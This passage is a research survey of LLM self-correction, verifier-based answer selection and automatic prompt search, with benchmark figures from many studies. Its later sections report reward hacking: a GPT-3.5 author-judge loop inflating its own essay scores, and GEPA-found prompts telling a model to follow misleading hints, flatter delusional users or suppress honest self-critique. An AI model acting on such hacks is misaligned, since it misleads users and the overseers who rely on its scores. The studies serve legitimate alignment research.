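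Reflexion, a method from 2023, has the model criticise a failed attempt and then try again. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) points out that the method relies on signals such as correctness labels to guide the retries.

Both methods follow a single line of drafts. Tree of Thoughts instead builds a tree of partial solutions, such as a crossword with two words filled in. The model proposes several next steps, rates them, follows the promising ones and backtracks from dead ends. *THOUGHTSCULPT* (Chi, Yang and Klein, 2024) added steps that change a word already filled in, and its search also favours branches that it has rarely tried. When GPT-3.5 rewrote story outlines to make them more interesting, the average score was 66 out of 100 with Self-Refine, 72 with Tree of Thoughts and 90 with THOUGHTSCULPT. The scores came from a separate model that was not used in the search, and human readers also preferred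 THOUGHTSCULPT's outlines.

### When a second look pays off

Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after one revision is

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)f$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the change in accuracy, $(1-p)f - ps$, so revision helps only if

$$(1-p)\,f > p\,s$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and revision makes 5% of those answers, or four, wrong. To raise its score, the model has to fix more than four of its 20 wrong answers, or over 20% of them. A model that starts with 95 correct answers and spoils the same share has to fix more than 95% of its errors. Revision therefore gets harder to justify as first answers improve, unless the model also becomes very good at leaving correct answers alone.

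*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often open-weight models fix wrong answers and spoil right ones when they revise. Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions both fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model spoiled 19% of its right answers but still gained 25.5 points, because only 17% of its answers were right to begin with. The 70B model spoiled just 5% but lost 1.1 points, because it started with 89% right and needed to fix 46% of its wrong answers to break even.

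Part of the small model's gain may come from more readable formatting rather than better reasoning. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, and *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that a second draft can look like a correction when only its format has improved.

In tests of 29 models on three tasks, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task combinations. Zhang also trained classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to revise it. Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to the reading questions were 81% accurate. Revising all of them cut accuracy to 72%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86%. On a causal reasoning task, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but using the classifier left it at 56%. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

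By the same rule, if $f$ and $s$ stay constant over many rounds, accuracy moves towards $f/(f+s)$ wherever it starts. If each round fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, the limit is 80%, so a model that starts at 40% improves and one that starts at 95% gets worse. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Liu and Meng that treats repeated revision in this way, as random movement between a right state and a wrong one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if revision never spoils a right answer, accuracy after $t$ rounds is $1-(1-f)^t(1-p)$, which tends to 100%.

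Real rates probably don't stay constant, because models fix the easy errors first. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) allowed up to five passes and found almost no further gain after the first revision. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models fixed 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one, and suggests that strong models' remaining errors are more fundamental. If so, a stronger model has fewer errors to fix and fixes a smaller share of them.

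### The dispute over reasoning

The optimism of early 2023 didn't last long. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) first repeated the set-up of earlier work, including Reflexion, which used correct-answer labels to decide when the model should stop revising. They then removed the labels.

| GPT-3.5 | First answer | Revised, with labels | Revised twice, no labels |
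|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

GPT-4's accuracy also fell when it revised its answers without labels, from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues tried several wordings of the request for criticism with two other models, and accuracy fell in every case.

In the break-even rule, the labels set $s$ to zero, because they kept the model from revising right answers. They also let guessing raise the score. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that picked at random among those it hadn't tried would fix half of its errors in two rounds. That would account for about 12 of the 14 points that GPT-3.5 gained.

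Huang and colleagues found two other reasons why earlier gains looked too good. The first was the number of responses used. When several copies of ChatGPT debated mathematics problems, using nine responses in all, they reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The second was a weak first prompt. In *Self-Refine*'s concept task, the first prompt had not clearly told the model to include every concept, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%. With that instruction added, the first draft covered 82%, and revision lowered this to 75%.

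They limited their conclusion to reasoning, noting that models may well be able to tell whether a response is inappropriate even if they can't find the mistake in a calculation. That fits the results in *Self-Refine*, where gains were smallest in mathematics.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

Reasoning models often check and correct themselves within their thoughts. In *REFINEBENCH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes them better at revising a finished response. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and a response passed only if the judge, GPT-4.1, answered yes to every item.

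In self-guided revision, the model could rewrite its response up to four times with no hint of what was wrong. In guided revision, the prompt listed the checklist items that its last response had failed. The table gives the share of responses that passed.

| Model | First response | After self-guided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
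| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Reasoning models did slightly better than the others at self-guided revision, but none gained more than 2.6 points overall. Gains were sometimes larger in single fields, such as 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 in law. DeepSeek-R1's thoughts became 70% shorter after the first turn, and in later turns it mostly confirmed what it had already written.

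Much of the difficulty is knowing what to fix. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the full checklist while revising, its pass rate reached 76%. However, the comparison makes guided revision look better than it is, because the feedback comes from the same checklist used for grading. Lee and colleagues also wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the answer. The strict pass mark also hides partial progress, since a response that improves from meeting five items to meeting eight still fails.

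Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps much less. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, researchers told five models which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong. This beat unaided reflection by only 1.1 to 7.4 points. Guessing among the other three options would have fixed a third of the wrong answers, and most of the models fixed fewer than that. So at least on these questions, the models had trouble correcting errors even when they didn't have to detect them.

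Even complete feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write texts that followed rules a program can check, such as an exact word count or a required word in a given position. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size explained only part of this, as Llama 3.1 8B reached 76% and Qwen3 32B only 56%. Llama's advantage came partly from better revision, since it succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other small models when all four revised identical drafts. In failed runs, the model often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

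For the best current models, then, acting on precise feedback about simple rules is close to solved. Results are more mixed when models revise without feedback, and they depend on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the clearest gains on logic puzzles where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on these puzzles on average, and Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. But on multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

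These results are more encouraging than those from 2023 and suggest that the claim that models "cannot self-correct" was too broad, even for reasoning. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so a majority vote might achieve some of the gain with less compute.

*SIRIS* (November 2026) asks models whether a recommendation drawn from a flawed computer simulation still holds, then lets them review their decision. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only 2.

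### Choosing among several attempts

A model can also write several answers and pick one, which requires judgement but no rewriting. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain tested this on 86 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem. At least one solution was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 41.9%.

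The model's judgement was of some use. Jain calculates that the model's picks recovered 36% of the possible gain from sampling, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the possible gain.

Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge from another model family raised the share of correct picks by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker judge lowered it by 2.3. With 86 problems, these differences amount to three problems and two, which is weak evidence on its own. However, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports the first result. It found that judges from another family helped more than self-checking, and that the benefit shrank as solver and judge became more alike, as one would expect if similar models miss the same errors.

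Some errors may be hard for any judge to detect. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether models can find mistakes in difficult mathematical solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's, so a model's bias towards its own reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

If a program checks the answers, the system can keep sampling until one passes. This works well with a proof checker that never accepts a false proof. Software tests are less reliable because they accept some wrong programs, and more attempts don't make up for those errors.

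The previous section's formula for the share of accepted outputs that are right doesn't include the number of attempts. Training can raise $p$, the share of all outputs that are right, from one round to the next, but here the weights are fixed, so $p$ stays the same. Suppose 10% of a model's programs for some task are right ($p = 0.1$), and the tests accept every right program ($a = 1$) and 5% of wrong ones ($b = 0.05$). Then 69% of the programs that pass are right, no matter how many attempts the model makes before one passes.

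In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took short programs that had passed a standard set of tests and ran a much more thorough set on them. Weaker models' programs failed the thorough tests more often. One program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also rounded off decimals, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

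Extra attempts can even do harm across many tasks. Models soon write a right program for the easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass the checker are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The best number was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even if computing were free. The models are old, but the limit applies to any model whose checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

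### When the author grades its own essay

A test suite can't check the quality of an essay, and a judge's score can drift away from it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote each essay five times. Three human readers then scored each version with the same rubric, without knowing which round it came from.

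With GPT-3.5, reward hacking occurred without any training. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, while human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or declined.

A second copy of GPT-3.5, given one essay at a time and none of the conversation, produced scores close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5's weakness as a judge of essays does not fully explain why the original judge's scores differed. The gap depended more on whether author and judge were given the same history. When both were given the previous version, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and they diverged further when both were given the previous three. When one was given a single version and the other three, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

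Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. If so, hiding the earlier drafts from the judge would be a simple safeguard. The effect was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores rose in the later rounds. The experiment covered only two models and one kind of essay. Author and judge were always the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether using a different model as judge would have avoided the problem.

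### Mistakes left in the context

Errors become more likely as a chain of steps gets longer. If each step is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of $t$ right steps in a row is $q^t$. That chance falls to one half after $\ln(0.5)/\ln(q)$ steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make a reliable chain about ten times longer.

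Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the errors are not independent. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning first, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

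To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. A step counted as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, so the decline was not just due to old errors carrying forward. Larger models were more accurate after a long record without errors, but errors in the record still made them less accurate, possibly because a language model learns to continue text in a way that resembles what came before, which makes another mistake more likely after a record full of them.

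Qwen3 models that wrote a thought before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation, or that the models may have started each turn fresh because the system removed their earlier thoughts. Removing the history also helped models that did not write thoughts, but asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

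Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft in the prompt so that the model can learn from its mistakes, but this could instead lead the model to repeat them. Deleting the drafts may not be enough to prevent this. Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier conversation from runs in which the model had begun repeating itself, leaving only the current draft and its exact feedback. This changed how often models escaped the repetition but did not reliably improve their final success.

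## Benchmark trials of automatic prompt search

Prompt search also leaves the model's weights fixed, but it revises reusable instructions instead of individual answers. Researchers usually test it on benchmarks with answer keys. The search learns from one set of questions and compares prompts on a second, the validation set. Researchers then score the winning prompt on a test set that the search never used.

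### From lists of instructions to written criticism

The first prompt search methods for modern language models generated many instructions and kept the best. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) traces how this approach developed. APE gives a model worked examples and has it propose instructions that fit them. OPRO also shows the model earlier instructions and their scores, so that each proposal can build on what worked. Textual gradients replace the score with a written criticism of the prompt's failures, which guides the next rewrite. TextGrad extends this to systems with several connected parts, passing criticism back from the final output to each part. MIPROv2 searches over instructions and worked examples together, using a statistical model fitted to past scores to predict which combinations are worth testing.

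A related method searches over the opening words of the model's thought instead of over the prompt. *ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three reasoning models and raised average accuracy by only 0.1 to 3.2 points, but cut output length by 12% to 34%.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with evolutionary search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may call a model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. It scores the starting prompt on every validation question, puts it in a pool, and then repeats five steps:

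1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a minibatch, a small random batch of training questions. Record the thoughts, tool calls, responses and scores, along with any text the checker produces, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Give this record to a language model, the optimiser, which reflects in writing on what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the system has several prompts, GEPA rewrites them in turn.
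4. Run the new prompt on the same minibatch, and discard it if the average score doesn't rise.
5. Otherwise, score it on every validation question and add it to the pool.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The rule for picking a prompt in step 1 keeps the search from settling too early on one approach. For each validation question, GEPA finds the prompts with the top score. It drops a prompt if another scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. It then picks among the rest at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the top score. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only 4. GEPA drops B because A solves the same questions and one more. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. C has the lowest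 average score, but it is the only prompt that solves question 4, so keeping it lets the search build on whatever makes that possible.

The resulting prompts can be long and specific. One system searched for documents twice to answer a question, and its starting prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA replaced this line with instructions to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

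### What the search gained

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, the weight-training method described in the first section. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. HotpotQA and HoVer require information from several documents, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and PUPA rewards good answers that leak little private information. The last two benchmarks in the table test mathematics.

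| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 64.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 86.3 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 52.4 |

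GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO 3.7. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, mostly to score prompts on the validation set, while GRPO used 24,000. This is strong evidence that prompt search can be cheap and effective, but it doesn't show that prompts are a better place than weights to store what a model learns. GEPA's optimiser also read written feedback about each failure, whereas GRPO had only the score. (The two approaches can also be combined, which the next section takes up.)

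GRPO led on AIME-2025, 38% to 32%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the lead is about two problems. Still, instructions plausibly help more with the habits a task requires than with hard mathematics.

Some searches produced prompts that scored lower than the starting prompt. MIPROv2 did so on three of the six benchmarks. The merging variant of GEPA, which combines prompts from different lines of descent, lowered the IFBench score from 36.9 to 28.2. The starting prompt stays in GEPA's pool, so the prompt that replaced it must have scored at least as well on the validation questions.

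The rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite made a large difference. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. A version that always rewrote the current best prompt reached only 54.9, and its final prompt for IFBench scored lower than the starting prompt.

Prompts that GEPA found with the weaker Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0. MIPROv2 reached 58.7, TextGrad 59.1 and GEPA 65.2 when they searched with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 Mini had started at only 38%. The transfer suggests that the prompts mostly described the task and didn't depend on one model's quirks. Answer keys and similar checks had selected the prompts, so the result doesn't show a model outdoing its judge.

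Gains also depend on how good the starting prompt is. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, and accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.8%. In Agrawal and colleagues' runs with the same model, it rose from 38% to 69%. The set-ups differed, but the starting scores are much further apart than the final scores, so a weak starting prompt probably explains much of the larger gain. Early trials of self-refinement also used weak starting prompts.

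A short edit can also do a lot of harm. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that lowered accuracy while containing everything needed to solve the task. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a request for a particular answer format. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder text from the format instruction instead of an answer. This supports Wahi's argument, from the section on mathematical models, that limiting the length of an edit doesn't limit its effect.

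### Real differences and noise

Prompt search can only work if it can tell good prompts from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variation in prompts' scores into two parts. Suppose the true accuracies of $N$ prompts on a question have variance $\sigma^2$, and the search estimates each accuracy from $M$ sampled responses. For a prompt with true accuracy $p$, a single response has variance $p(1-p)$. If $v$ is the average of this over the prompts, the expected variance of the estimates is

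$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{v}{M} \;+\; \sigma^2$$

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as $M$ grows. The second is the real difference between prompts. If 16 prompts average 60% with 50 responses each, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, noise makes up 92% of the variance in their scores and the top scorer is probably lucky. If the standard deviation is 10 points, noise makes up about 30%.

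The real differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller than the noise on AIME. When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better prompts, accuracy rose on IFBench but not on AIME. GEPA produced the same pattern with the small model they used.

Training on more questions didn't solve the problem on AIME, because a prompt that helps with one question may hurt with another, so the prompts' average scores over many questions become nearly equal. Gao and colleagues had more success training only on the two AIME questions where the prompts' scores differed most. The resulting prompt also improved performance on other reasoning benchmarks and helped a larger model from the same family.

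### The best of many equal prompts

Picking the top scorer also exaggerates how good it is. Imagine 20 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and test each on 50 questions. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent best prompt scores about 60 + 1.87 × 6.9, or 73%. The search seems to have gained 13 points and has gained nothing.

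With 100 equally accurate prompts, the highest measured score rises to about 77%, so a longer search overstates accuracy more. Testing the 20 prompts on 200 questions lowers their highest score to about 66%. These figures assume that the scores vary independently. In practice, prompts tested on the same questions tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, which narrows the gap between the highest score and the true accuracy.

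GEPA's minibatch test is noisy for the same reason. Under the same assumptions, a rewrite no better than its parent scores higher than it on a set of ten questions 41% of the time. The full validation that follows should catch many of these false improvements, but it is the part of the search that takes the most compute.

Zhou and Cheng tried to reduce the computation spent on validation. Their method builds a pool of 100 prompts using only small local tests, then fully validates 20 of them and returns the best. The GEPA runs they compared it with used 30 full validations. One version chooses the 20 at random. The other uses a small neural network to predict which prompts will score well, and adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already tested. One version or the other came first in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark, with gains of up to 11.2 points over the starting prompt.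 Neither random selection nor the predictor consistently beat the other. Validating fewer prompts also limits the selection bias, since each extra validation is another chance for a prompt to score well by luck.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent*, by Li and colleagues, describes a method in which the agent that runs the search looks back over all the results and picks a prompt or writes a new one, instead of automatically returning the prompt with the top validation score. On small, noisy benchmarks, the agent's choice sometimes did better on the test set than the prompt with the top validation score. With the same number of calls to the model being prompted, this method beat GEPA on all four prompt benchmarks, including 53% against 42% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of software tasks. But the final choice is only one of several differences between the two methods.

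### Answers fixed and answers broken

An average score can hide how many answers a new prompt changes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) recorded which answers each new prompt fixed and which it broke. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for up to three rounds, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini answered the questions. In the 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation set but only 5.2 on the test set. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of these searches, but test accuracy fell in three of those 12.

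| Task and model | Validation change (points) | Test change (points) | Test answers fixed | Test answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |

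Selection bias would produce this kind of shrinkage, but so could tailoring the prompt to the validation questions, which the optimiser had access to from the second round on. In a separate check, accuracy reached 95.3% when the optimiser had access to the test questions themselves, compared with 73.4% when it didn't.

The break-even rule for self-refinement applies here too. On the hearsay questions, GPT-4o-mini started with 35 of 49 answers right. The new prompt fixed more than half of the 14 wrong answers but broke about a quarter of the right ones. Average accuracy therefore fell by only one question, even though 17 answers changed. Some of these changes may be random, because answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't.

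Showing the optimiser which answers its last edit had fixed or broken reduced the turnover on the hearsay task from 5.2 training questions per round to 3.1. It didn't improve accuracy, and test scores fell by more than five points with or without this information. The experiment was small, with five runs per condition.

### Rewriting the judge's own prompt

Most of these trials try to improve the model that answers the questions, but Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used prompt search on a judge. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as skeptic, advocate and subject expert, debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and a fixed rule then combined their votes. Ji tried seven sets of rewritten prompts for the three roles, found with searches modelled on GEPA.

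The best prompt set raised accuracy on 120 new claims from 53.3% to 59.2%, correcting seven cases and making none worse. In all seven, the panel had abstained under the old prompts and now gave the right verdict, so the search changed when the panel gave a verdict but did not improve what it could detect. The gain is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correction for the seven comparisons, and repeated runs with the original prompts differed by about 3 points. A second test on 120 other claims gave a similar gain of 5 points, which is encouraging.

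For 49 of the 120 claims, no set of prompts led the panel to the right verdict. In 40 of these cases, the panel rejected a claim that the evidence supported. This looks like a systematic error, and none of the seven prompt rewrites removed it. The copies of the model shared the same evidence and weights, so there may have been little new information for better wording to draw out.

Ji's trial also shows the danger of small validation sets. Two sets of prompts tied at 16 out of 24 on the questions used during the search. On the 120 new claims, one scored 59.2% and the other scored 50.8%, which was worse than the original.

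### Requirements that nobody scores

A real prompt usually contains requirements that the score ignores, such as an output format or a rule about citations, so the search can break them without lowering the score. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, preregistered a test of this, fixing their hypotheses and measures before the main runs. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad with Claude Haiku 4.5 answering the questions. For the two question-answering benchmarks, the starting prompt told the model to respond with only a JSON object, to keep the answer within 20 words, and to write "UNANSWERABLE" if the context didn't contain the answer. On HotpotQA it also had to cite only titles that appeared in the context. The only feedback the optimisers received was whether the answer was right.

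By the preregistered measure, all three methods broke requirements. The damage was large on HotpotQA, where the share of answers violating the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 points while accuracy also rose sharply. The other two benchmarks showed little or no damage.

Han and Kim then examined the failures in an unplanned analysis. Violations of the citation, length and abstention rules rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. The new prompts had led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. The experiment limited each response to 200 tokens, and many responses reached the limit before any answer appeared. The preregistered rules counted such a response as violating every requirement that applied to it. These responses accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations.

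To test this explanation, they ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Right answers, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer, 1,024-token limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
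| Change in citation violations, 200-token limit (points) | – | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
| Change in citation violations, 1,024-token limit (points) | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With more room, the new prompts were more accurate and the citation violations fell slightly below their original level. The length and abstention rules were almost unaffected. So the broad claim that prompt search erodes unscored requirements doesn't hold here, but a narrower problem with output format remains. Between 26% and 62% of responses still began with reasoning, although the prompt still specified JSON and nothing else. A program that expects pure JSON would fail on all of these responses. The accuracy score didn't count these failures because the scoring software looked for the first JSON object in the response.

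Reading the new prompts would not have revealed the problem either, because in 61 of 63 cases the key phrase of the requirement was still there. One simple safeguard rejected any prompt that increased violations on the validation set, but on HotpotQA this ruled out every improved prompt. Another simple safeguard gave no credit to answers that broke a rule. It made GEPA's output much more likely to be valid JSON but lowered accuracy by 6 points.

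These results come from one task model, and each search explored at most ten prompts. With the starting prompt, over 90% of outputs already broke the strict format rule, usually because the model wrapped the JSON in formatting marks, so further damage to the format would have been hard to detect.

### Can people read the reward hacking?

Han and Kim's score was accurate but incomplete. A score that rewards bad behaviour is more dangerous, though the resulting hacks may be easier to spot in a prompt than in a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* by running GEPA with deliberately flawed scores in three settings.

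The first task used multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a fake piece of grading code. The score rewarded the model for following the hint. In the second, users described delusional ideas, such as being tracked through a phone that was switched off. The score rewarded good responses to users who were sceptical of AI, but agreement with users who trusted it. In the third, the model had to write a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, then critique the chain thoroughly. The learned judge also saw the critique, so an honest critique could lower the score.

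Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks, and three stronger models each served as the optimiser in turn. In most runs, the optimiser was instructed to look for reward hacks because it otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest them. The table gives results for the highest-scoring prompt in each setting, or the range across the six types of hint. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the hacking rate is calculated only over cases where hacking was possible.

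| Setting | Proxy score | True score | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts usually described the hack openly. One told the model to use any answer it found in the question's metadata. The word-chain prompt told it to state "Valid" confidently for every link and never express doubt.

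Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model's weights with reinforcement learning on the same scores. This produced no rewritten prompt, so they checked whether the trained models' thoughts stated the hack. Among the systems that hacked most on word chains, the prompt stated the hack in 93% of hacked cases when the optimiser had been told to look for hacks. The figure was 32% in the one ordinary GEPA run that hacked this often, and 1% for the trained models' thoughts. On delusional ideas, the thoughts of the models that hacked most stated the hack about 45% of the time. A second judge would have put that figure nearer 75%, but the prompts still stated the hack more often.

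Biddulph and Carroll's choice of hacks favours prompts over thoughts. The hacks need no reasoning, so the trained models could use them without mentioning them in their thoughts. With a complicated exploit, such as one in a coding task, thoughts might be just as revealing as prompts.

Readable prompts are also easy to correct. Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the passages that encouraged hacking. When that model was given a description of the hack, the hacking rate on word chains fell from 47% to 25% and the true score rose from 0.39 to 0.49. When it was given only a general definition of reward hacking, the rate fell only to 43%, because it did not flag an instruction to leave out the critique. A person who knew what users had asked for would probably have spotted the problem. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific description.

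Prompts can also cause hacking without describing it. One prompt described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and this alone made the model copy the script's answer more often. A prompt is unlikely to mention a bad habit that the model already has. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself, so the prompts did not need to discourage self-criticism. A clean-looking prompt is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an openly bad prompt is of danger. In two of the three settings, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did, so prompt search may miss hacks that training would find.

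### When there is no answer key

Most of these trials used an answer key or a program both to select prompts and to measure the final gain. For essays or advice, a trained judge model would have to do both. Testing on more questions would reduce selection bias, but the judge model would still miss the same kinds of errors.

Suppose a judge always approves one kind of wrong answer, such as a confident reply with an invented source, and a new prompt raises the share of these replies from 5% to 15%. If the extra replies replace mistakes that the judge used to catch, the judge's score rises by ten points while the true score stays the same. If they replace right answers, the judge's score stays the same while the true score falls by ten points. A new test set guards against a prompt that fits the old questions too closely, but however large it is, it would not reveal either error, because the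 judge would be wrong about the new questions in the same way. A later section describes an optimiser that gamed its judge in actual use.

The written feedback would probably get worse as well. GEPA's optimiser could learn from compiler errors or from a list of the requirements that a response had failed. Without such outside feedback, a model has to find the faults itself, which models often failed to do in the self-refinement experiments. The privacy benchmark comes closest to an open-ended task, but in Mitra and Mahmud's version the learned judge still compared each answer with a reference, and a program counted the leaked details.

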